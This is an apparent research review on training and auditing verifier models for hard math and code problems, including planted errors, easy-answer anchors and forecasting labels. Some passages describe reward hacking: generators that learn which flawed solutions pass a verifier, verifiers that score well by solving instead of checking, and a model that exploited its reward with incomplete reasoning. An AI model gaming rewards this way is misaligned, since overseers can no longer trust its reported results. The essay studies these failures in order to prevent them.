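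The drop from ProcessBench to *Hard2Verify* has several possible causes. *Hard2Verify* has harder problems, but it also has stronger generators, many more open-ended answers and a stricter standard of justification. The generators clearly matter. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all caught errors more easily in Claude's solutions, which were the weakest, and the two stronger verifiers did worst on Gemini's. A verifier can therefore become less accurate as its generator improves, even if the problems stay the same.

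Pandit and colleagues are more optimistic about how verifying compares with solving. They had each of the three generators judge its own solutions, and the share of steps it judged correctly was usually higher than the share it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a verifier that accepts every step would make the two shares equal. A higher share means only that the model rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

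The step-labelling score of gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made little difference. Huang and colleagues also found little benefit from extra votes.

These models are from 2025. Newer ones are probably better, though GPT-5.5 still accepted about 27% of the invalid proofs in tests by Kong and colleagues.

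### Training on answers that are easy to check

In experiments, "hard-to-verify" often has a narrower sense. The problem has a reference answer, but a simple program cannot reliably check whether the model's answer is equivalent to it. The answer might be a matrix, a piecewise function or a set whose elements can appear in any order.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov et al., 2025) measured how well a learned reward model handles such problems. It tested AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, on 750 answers, about half of them correct. With a threshold score of 1, the model accepted 91.7% of the correct answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 7 reduced those rates to 62.4% and 18.1%, and increased the share of accepted answers that were correct from 67.7% to 78.5%. If the model accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates on problems where only 10%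 of answers are correct, those shares would fall to 18% and 28%.

Their training method, HERO, lets the reward model rank answers only within two groups, which a rule-based program creates by accepting or rejecting each answer after comparing it with the reference. With a narrow range of 0.05, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so no rejected answer can outscore an accepted one. If the program rejects every answer, however, only the reward model separates them. Standard GRPO would then divide by the small spread in scores, so even these small differences would produce a full-sized update. The narrow range therefore gives little protection on problems where the program finds no correct answer.

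To test transfer, Tao and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 easy-to-check problems, 2,000 hard-to-check problems, or 1,000 of each. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of hard-to-check problems, as graded by a language model that had the reference answers.

| Training problems | Qwen3-4B, program only | Qwen3-4B, HERO | OctoThinker-8B, program only | OctoThinker-8B, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
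| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1 | 47.1 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Easy to check | 57.1 | 66.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| Hard to check | 54.2 | 56.5 | 27.8 | 34.6 |
| Half of each | 58.9 | 64.1 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

Training on easy-to-check problems improved performance on hard-to-check ones in every case. With HERO, it worked much better than training on hard-to-check problems for Qwen, but slightly worse for OctoThinker. Part of the advantage probably comes from cleaner rewards, because the checking program wrongly rejects many correct answers in complicated formats. The experiment supports using easy-to-check problems to train a generator, but it provides less evidence about verifiers because the reward model never changed.

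In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) examined how much the checker's quality matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two problem collections, DeepScaleR and the Principia Collection, using three different checkers to compare its answers with the reference answers. DeepScaleR mostly has short answers, such as numbers, while the Principia Collection requires equations, sets, matrices and other complex objects. Before training, the model averaged 13.3% across the tests.

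| Checker used in training | After DeepScaleR | After Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| Small model trained to compare answers | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice of checker hardly mattered when answers were easy to compare, but it determined the outcome of training when they were complicated. The small model agreed with human judgments on 83% of 168 difficult cases, all ones where the rule-based program and another model, o3, had disagreed. That figure doesn't measure the small model's accuracy on ordinary answers, but a developer who saw it might still have expected the model to be a good enough checker. Training with it on the Principia Collection left the generator worse than before.

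Hase and colleagues' measure also applies to these results. On the tests that require complex answers, the model scored 11.3% before training and 29.7% after training on the Principia Collection with the strong checker. Training on DeepScaleR gave 27.4% with the same checker, or 88% of that improvement, and 24.1% with the rule-based program, or 70%. The two collections differ in more than answer format, so these percentages are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that easy-to-check problems with a reliable reward are a safer choice than hard-to-check problems with a doubtful one.

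### Why a correction might carry over

To judge an olympiad solution, a verifier has to check whether an equation follows from the one before it, whether a theorem's conditions hold, and whether a variable keeps the same meaning throughout. Easy problems require the same checks. If a verifier has learned from easy problems that it's wrong to count a number's divisors by multiplying the exponents in its prime factorization without first adding 1 to each, it can reject the same mistake in a long number theory proof.

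Kamoi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their verifiers were trained on labelled steps in simple formal problems and also got better at finding wrong steps in olympiad solutions.

An answer key gives less assurance, because a verifier can earn full reward on easy anchors by solving the problems itself instead of checking the given solutions. Khalifa and colleagues found that reasoning models that had not been trained as verifiers sometimes did this when told to check a solution. Two verifiers with the same accuracy on easy problems could therefore behave very differently on problems they can't solve.

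### Why it might not

A verifier that was well tuned on short solutions can become less accurate on long ones just because they have more steps. If it wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, it passes 95% of correct five-step solutions but only 61% of correct 50-step solutions. The developer could make the verifier more lenient so that it accepts more of the correct long solutions, but it would then miss more errors.

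Hard problems also produce new kinds of error. Pandit and colleagues describe two that ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B failed to catch. In one solution, Gemini proved that an equality holds at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. In another, Claude split a proof into cases and left one out. Each line can look reasonable because the mistake is in what the argument leaves out. Short calculations give a verifier little practice at finding errors like these.

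The generator makes this worse by learning which errors pass. Suppose again that a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and that each type of solution grows in proportion to its pass rate. The verifier's false acceptances could be random, so that any wrong solution has a 10% chance of passing, or they could all come from one type of flaw that always passes and initially accounts for a tenth of the wrong solutions. The table shows the share of solutions that are correct in each case.

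| Round | Easy problems, random errors | Easy problems, one flaw | Hard problems, random errors | Hard problems, one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | Over 99% | 97% | 90% | 47% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 93% | Nearly 100% | 28% |

The two kinds of error have identical effects in the first round. By round ten, most solutions to the hard problems contain the flaw, while 93% of solutions to the easy ones are still correct. The flaw spreads further on hard problems because flawed solutions start out almost as common there as correct ones. A developer who audited only the easy problems would see a small decline and might ignore it.

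Easy anchors can stop this flaw if it also appears in easy solutions, because the answer key marks those solutions wrong and the verifier can learn to reject the flaw everywhere. They cannot stop a flaw that appears only on hard problems, such as a missing case in a long argument, because the verifier never sees a labelled example. **Whether easy anchors protect hard judgments therefore depends largely on whether the generator's most rewarding mistakes also occur on easy problems.**

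### What fixed verifiers leave open

Most tests of transfer keep the generator, the verifier, or both fixed. Pandit and colleagues judged a fixed set of solutions with fixed verifiers, and Khalifa and colleagues used a trained verifier to select solutions from a fixed generator. In the reinforcement learning runs by Sun and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues, the generator changed but the learned evaluator did not. None of these experiments shows how errors on hard problems change while a verifier keeps learning from easy anchors.

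Continued training could make transfer better or worse. New labels on easy problems would correct any shared mistake soon after the generator adopted it. But the verifier might specialise in short solutions, or become strict only on problems that look like anchors. *RL Tango* trained both models together, but all its training problems had known answers, so it does not test anchors limited to easy problems.

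Aggarwal and colleagues trained a judge on solutions from the generator it would later reward. They report that this judge led to better generators than did judges trained on other models' solutions or GPT-OSS-120B without further training. This hints that a verifier needs to see solutions from the generator it will judge. Easy anchors supply the current generator's solutions, but only to easy problems. If the generator writes differently on hard problems, for example by citing theorems instead of calculating, the verifier may be no better prepared for those solutions than for another model's.

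### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would train a generator and a verifier together on problems of every level while hiding the answers to the hard ones. The runs would start from the same checkpoints and differ only in the anchors:

- **No anchors.** Pseudo-labels supply all the verifier's training.
- **Easy anchors.** The verifier gets true labels on levels 1 to 3 and pseudo-labels on levels 4 and 5.
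- **Anchors at every level.** The verifier gets the same number of true labels, spread over all five levels.
- **Easy anchors, then frozen.** The verifier learns from the easy labels before the generator starts training and never changes again.

After each round, the researchers would use the hidden answers to measure false accepts and false rejects at each difficulty level. They should test the verifier on the generator's current solutions and on a fixed set from the start of training. If errors rise only on the current solutions, the generator has shifted toward solutions the verifier misjudges. If they rise on both, the verifier itself has become less accurate.

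Researchers need to measure the verifier's ranking and calibration separately. They could measure ranking by how often the verifier scores a correct solution above a wrong one to the same problem, and calibration by comparing its stated confidence with its accuracy at each confidence level. If the verifier still ranks solutions well on hard problems but is poorly calibrated, a few labels on those problems might be enough to reset its thresholds. If it also ranks them poorly, it needs more training on hard problems.

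The false-accept rate on hard problems would also give a direct estimate of transfer. Suppose that after ten rounds it is 40% without anchors, 22% with easy anchors and 10% with anchors at every level. Easy anchors have then achieved 18 of the 30 percentage points of reduction achieved by anchors at every level, a transfer rate of 60%. Repeating the test with anchors from levels 1 and 2 only, and again with levels 1 to 4, would show how quickly transfer falls as the gap in difficulty between the anchors and the hard problems widens. The trend from round to round matters as much as the final figure, since easy anchors will not protect a longer run if their transfer rate starts at 90% and falls steadily.

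The result would be more convincing if the researchers did not use hidden answers to choose checkpoints, which Sun and colleagues' validation set allowed. They should also give easy and hard problems the same format, so that the verifier cannot recognise the anchors by their appearance, and repeat each run with different random seeds. Experts should grade a sample of the solutions to hard problems, because those with matching answers often contain a faulty step.

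Even this experiment could use only problems with known answers. Its results would apply to unsolved problems only if verifiers fail on both kinds in much the same way, and the researchers could not check that without labels for at least some of the unsolved problems.

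## How can hard problems be given trustworthy labels?

Trusted labels on easy problems cannot correct mistakes a verifier makes only on hard ones, so it also needs some labels on hard problems. Formal proofs and expert grades can supply a few. Developers can get more without judging a hard solution from scratch. They can insert an error into a correct solution, choose an answer and then write a problem that has it, give the labeller information that the generator lacks, or wait for events to reveal the answer. They can also raise the difficulty one level at a time and check the verifier at each level.

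### Planting an error in a correct solution

To plant an error, a developer takes a known-correct solution to a hard problem and makes one step wrong. For example, a sound proof of the earlier cubic inequality uses the factorisation (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and changing this to (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² makes the step false. The developer labels the original 1 and the altered version 0, and can make dozens of altered versions from one original. Because they know where the error is, they can also check whether a critique identifies it, which isn't possible with only an answer key.

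McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used this method to train CriticGPT, an early OpenAI model for reviewing code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were also asked to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT was trained on its scores.

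The training also helped with natural bugs, meaning mistakes by ChatGPT that a contractor had already noticed. On those programs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. In automated evaluations, critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both kinds of bug. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because contractors agree less about which critique is better when they have no known bug to look for.

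But CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Adding a search step that forced it to comment on more of the program made its critiques more thorough. The test on naturally occurring bugs was also fairly easy, since it contained only bugs that a person had already caught.

### Do planted errors stand in for natural ones?

Later tests suggest that planted errors are easier to catch. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve language models as reviewers of hardware designs. For 42 designs, one version had a planted bug and another had a natural bug, which a language model had introduced while writing the code. The reviewers missed the planted bug in 9 of 504 reviews (1.8%) and the natural bug in 28 of 504 (5.6%). They rejected correct designs about equally often in both tests. An audit that used only planted bugs would therefore have estimated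 the false-accept rate at about a third of the rate for natural bugs.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a much larger gap in software review. The F1 score, which is low if a reviewer misses many bugs or raises many false alarms, was 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. The planted bugs typically affected about five lines, followed familiar patterns and came one at a time. The real bugs included performance problems that a reviewer cannot see from the changed code alone, so planting does not explain the whole difference.

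Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that making planted errors more realistic may not be enough. They trained three small models to notice mistakes in their own working on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In one planted error, 9,872 + 86,380 becomes 106,252 instead of 96,252. The models learned to announce the mistake and redo the step. The researchers then tested each one on mistakes that the same base model had made after ordinary fine-tuning.

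| Model and task | Planted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The planted errors had covered the natural ones well. In multiplication, 10,000 random attempts at planting an error in a given step reproduced the model's exact mistake at least 95% of the time. The researchers conclude that the context of an error matters. A program can put a carrying error in any suitable addition, whereas a model makes one where the context leads it to the wrong sum. Even when a model detected its mistake, it often repeated the same wrong step. These models were checking their own work. A separate verifier might do better, but that is less likely if co-training leads it to share the model's errors.

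*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) got better results by also training the model that plants the errors. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrites a correct step to make it wrong, and another copy acts as the critic. The critic receives a reward of 1 for catching the error and −1 for missing it, and the model that planted the error receives the opposite. To confirm that a rewritten step is harmful, the system has the model that wrote the solution continue several times from each version. It keeps the pair only if at least 75% of continuations from the original step succeed and none from the rewritten step do.

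The critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, which has natural errors and human labels. This is good evidence that planted errors can teach a verifier about natural ones. However, both copies had first trained on step labels from PRM800K, a human-annotated dataset, so the system started with human help. The 75% rule also favours easier material, because on a problem the solver usually fails, the steps most likely to pass come after the hard part. A valid but unhelpful step might also stop every continuation from succeeding, and the system would then label it wrong.

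Another approach is to let the errors happen by accident. *BugPilot* (2025) asks a programming agent to add a feature to existing software and keeps the cases where this breaks the tests. Models trained to repair these accidental bugs did 2% better than models trained on deliberate ones, with half as many examples. *CORRECT* (2025) adapts a small set of human-annotated natural errors to new cases. *RXSynth* (2026) cites earlier research in which synthetic bugs selected for their similarity to real ones were better training data than a larger, unfiltered set.

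Whether synthetic bugs look realistic to people is a weaker test. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), eleven people with Python experience tried to tell synthetic bugs from real ones and were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. This does not show that the two kinds are equally hard for a verifier to catch.

### Choosing the answer first

A developer can also choose an answer and build a problem around it. The standard example is to multiply two known primes and ask for the factors of the product. The developer knows the only correct answer without factoring anything.

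Anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them, so this example needs no learned verifier. The method is more useful when the answer is also hard to check. Suppose a developer picks three different 150-digit primes, computes *n* = *p*³*q*²*r*, and asks how many positive divisors *n* has. The answer is (3+1)(2+1)(1+1) = 24, as it was for 360. Someone who sees only *n* would have to factor a 900-digit number to confirm that answer by the usual method, but the developer can label any final answer immediately.

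The label is certain, but the problem is unusual because few large numbers have this form. If the developer always used the same exponents, the generator could answer 24 every time without doing any mathematics, and the verifier could learn the same shortcut. Varying the exponents removes that shortcut, but others may remain.

*Global Lyapunov functions* (2024) describes both problems in a more serious application. A Lyapunov function proves that a system is stable because it never increases as the system moves, somewhat like energy in the presence of friction. Finding one for a given system is hard, so the researchers chose the function first and built a system to match. They warn that a model trained on such examples may do badly on systems chosen the usual way, and that a careless construction can leave the solution visible in the equations, so the model learns to extract it instead of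 discovering it.

When a model labels problems by solving them, the developer usually has to discard those it cannot solve reliably, which are the hard ones. Backward construction can avoid this loss. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) starts from trusted solutions and writes problem descriptions to fit them, partly to keep the difficult cases. A model can write a description that does not match the solution, so the method solves each new problem again as a check.

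As with any answer key, the label covers only the final answer and not the argument behind it.

### Giving the labeller extra information

A third method makes labelling easier by showing the labeller something the generator cannot see. Wu and Raghunathan gave one copy of their verifier a reference solution. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses documents, which are far more plentiful. One model plays two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer. As the Reasoner, it sees only the question and earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the Challenger's.

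The Challenger's reward depends on how often the Reasoner succeeds, and it favours questions of middling difficulty. If four of eight attempts match the Challenger's answer, the reward is 1, and if only one does, it is about 0.37.

The table gives average scores on eleven benchmarks. R-Zero is the self-play method that Yu and colleagues extended, and it uses no documents. In "Fixed Challenger", a larger model that does not learn during training writes the questions from the same documents.

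| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Fixed Challenger | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE had the best average on all four models. A fixed Challenger with documents beat R-Zero on only two of them, so access to documents is not enough by itself. When Liu and colleagues removed the documents from SPICE in a separate comparison, the average fell from 43.9% to 40.7%. The size of SPICE's lead needs independent confirmation, because its score on OctoThinker-8B is identical to the best competing score on seven of the eleven benchmarks, which would be a surprising coincidence.

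These results are weak evidence that the labels were correct. The system accepts any question that has the right format, without checking that the document supports the answer. In one example, a passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. The Challenger invents a planet whose moon, 374,000 km away, exactly covers a star the size of the Sun, and asks how far away the star is. The answer, 149.6 million km, appears in the passage as the Earth's distance from the Sun, but it is correct for the new question only because the Challenger worked out the right distance for the moon. If the Challenger had got that distance wrong, the answer would have been wrong too, even though the number appears in the passage.

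The documents in SPICE are a reliable anchor because training cannot change them, but the model being trained derives the answers from them, so training could make those answers less reliable. A developer could reduce this risk by having a separate, frozen model check each answer against the document and having people check a sample. SPICE also has no learned verifier. To train one, the developer would show it the question and the Reasoner's solution without the document, and reward it for agreeing with the checked answer.

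### Waiting for the outcome

Some questions have no trustworthy answer today but will have one later. For example, a model can predict the result of an election or experiment, and the developer can label the prediction once the result is known.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model this way, limiting it to information available when it made each prediction. The paper reports substantial improvements in accuracy and calibration over the untrained model. *AlphaBet* (2026) has the model forecast each event on several earlier dates, so that one outcome labels all those forecasts. Both systems train the forecaster rather than a separate verifier, but a verifier's stated confidence is also a forecast that a solution will turn out to be correct.

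*AlphaBet* also warns that GRPO can distort the probabilities a model reports. For example, suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and the model's two sampled forecasts are 20% and 30%. Each forecast's reward is the negative of its squared error.

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it does not | Average reward | Average GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.04 | −0.22 | +0.4 |
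| 30% | −0.49 | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.4 |

The correct forecast, 30%, has the higher average reward. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, which gives +1 to whichever forecast scores higher on a given outcome and −1 to the other. The 20% forecast scores higher 70% of the time, so training moves towards it, and would keep moving towards zero for the same reason. Training a verifier's confidence with GRPO could therefore make its calibration worse even if every label is correct. Leaving out the division avoids this.

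Experiments can supply labels in the same way. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains a model to predict which of two research ideas will perform better in tests. With reinforcement learning alone, the model consistently exploited the reward and wrote incomplete reasoning, even though the labels came from real outcomes. The researchers had to fine-tune it on examples of complete reasoning before using reinforcement learning.

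In mathematics, the outcome that provides a label may be a later proof or the discovery of an error. If a verifier had judged OpenAI's 722 manuscripts before their release, the withdrawal of three of them a day later would have provided labels for three of its verdicts. A later proof of a conjecture, like a Lean proof, shows that the statement is true but not that an earlier argument for it was correct.

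Delay also biases the set of labeled questions, because those that resolve within weeks may differ from those that take years. By the time a label arrives, the generator may be making different mistakes. A developer can avoid the wait by using past events, but their outcomes may already be in the model's training data.

### Raising the difficulty one level at a time

If a verifier is reliable at one level of difficulty, a developer could use it to label slightly harder problems and continue upward from there. The safest version checks each extension with external labels:

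1. Train the verifier with true labels at level 1.
2. Collect the current generator's solutions to level 2 problems, and have experts label a few hundred of them.
3. If the verifier's error rates on that sample are below a fixed limit, use its verdicts to label the other level 2 solutions and train on those.
4. If they are above the limit, buy more labels at level 2, retrain the verifier and audit it again with a new sample.
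5. Move to level 3 only after the verifier passes.

The limit on the verifier's error rate has to be fixed in advance. Suppose the verifier mislabels 2% of solutions at level 1, and each new level multiplies the error rate by 1.5 and adds one percentage point. The rates for the first five levels are then 2%, 4%, 7%, 11.5% and about 18%. A fixed limit of 5% stops the extension at level 3. A rule that allows a rise of up to five points from the previous level lets the extension continue to level 4, where the error rate is 11.5%.

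No published experiment appears to have tested this whole procedure, but there is some evidence of what happens without the audits. Liu and colleagues cite results for R-Zero, in which the accuracy of the majority-vote labels fell from 79% to 63% and performance began to decline after three or four rounds. The questions were also getting harder, so the fall in accuracy could have come from accumulated error, difficulty or both. *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond* (2025) gives a general reason to expect errors to accumulate. A model cannot reproduce its training data perfectly, so the data it generates differs from the original, and the next model inherits that difference and has its own limitations too.

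Researchers could measure how quickly the errors grow by using problems whose difficulty a program controls. *RLVE* (2025) provides tasks, such as sorting a list, with a difficulty setting and a program that checks the answers. They could hide the checker's results above difficulty level 1, extend the verifier to harder problems step by step, and then compare its labels with the hidden results. For problems without a difficulty setting, *SynthRL* (2025) generates harder versions of existing questions and checks their correctness and difficulty.

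Each audit needs some expert labels, though far fewer than full training would, so nobody can confirm that the procedure works on problems that experts cannot judge.

### Combining the methods

| Method | What it labels | Main cost | Resemblance to the generator's normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Wrong solutions and their faults; the originals supply right ones | Trusted solutions, and a check that each change is harmful | Similar style if the generator wrote the original, but the errors may be in unnatural places |
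| Backward construction | Final answers, right or wrong | Designing the construction; little for each extra problem | Genuine solutions to unusual problems |
| Extra information | Answers, right or wrong | Documents or reference solutions, and checks on the answers taken from them | Genuine solutions, but only on subjects that the sources cover |
| Delayed outcomes | Predictions and claims, right or wrong | Waiting, and many outcomes to average out luck | Genuine outputs, often from an older generator |
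| Stepwise extension | Solutions, right or wrong, with some errors by the verifier | A few hundred expert labels per level | Genuine current outputs |

A verifier can learn to recognise where a solution came from instead of judging whether it is correct. If all the wrong solutions to hard problems contain planted errors and all the right ones come from textbooks, the verifier can earn full reward by accepting textbook prose. A developer should therefore plant errors in the generator's own correct solutions, as Chen and colleagues did with solutions by other language models, and also train the verifier on the unaltered versions.

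The audit should use natural errors, even if training does not. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses both natural and artificial errors in a proof-checking test. Some of its proofs come from a theorem prover, with errors inserted at random, and the rest contain mistakes that language models made. The natural cases were harder to grade because some proofs broke the test's formal rules but were arguably sound in spirit. Natural errors can also lack clear labels. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly buggy designs were equivalent to the correct ones and had failed their tests because of simulator quirks. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers seemed to have missed.
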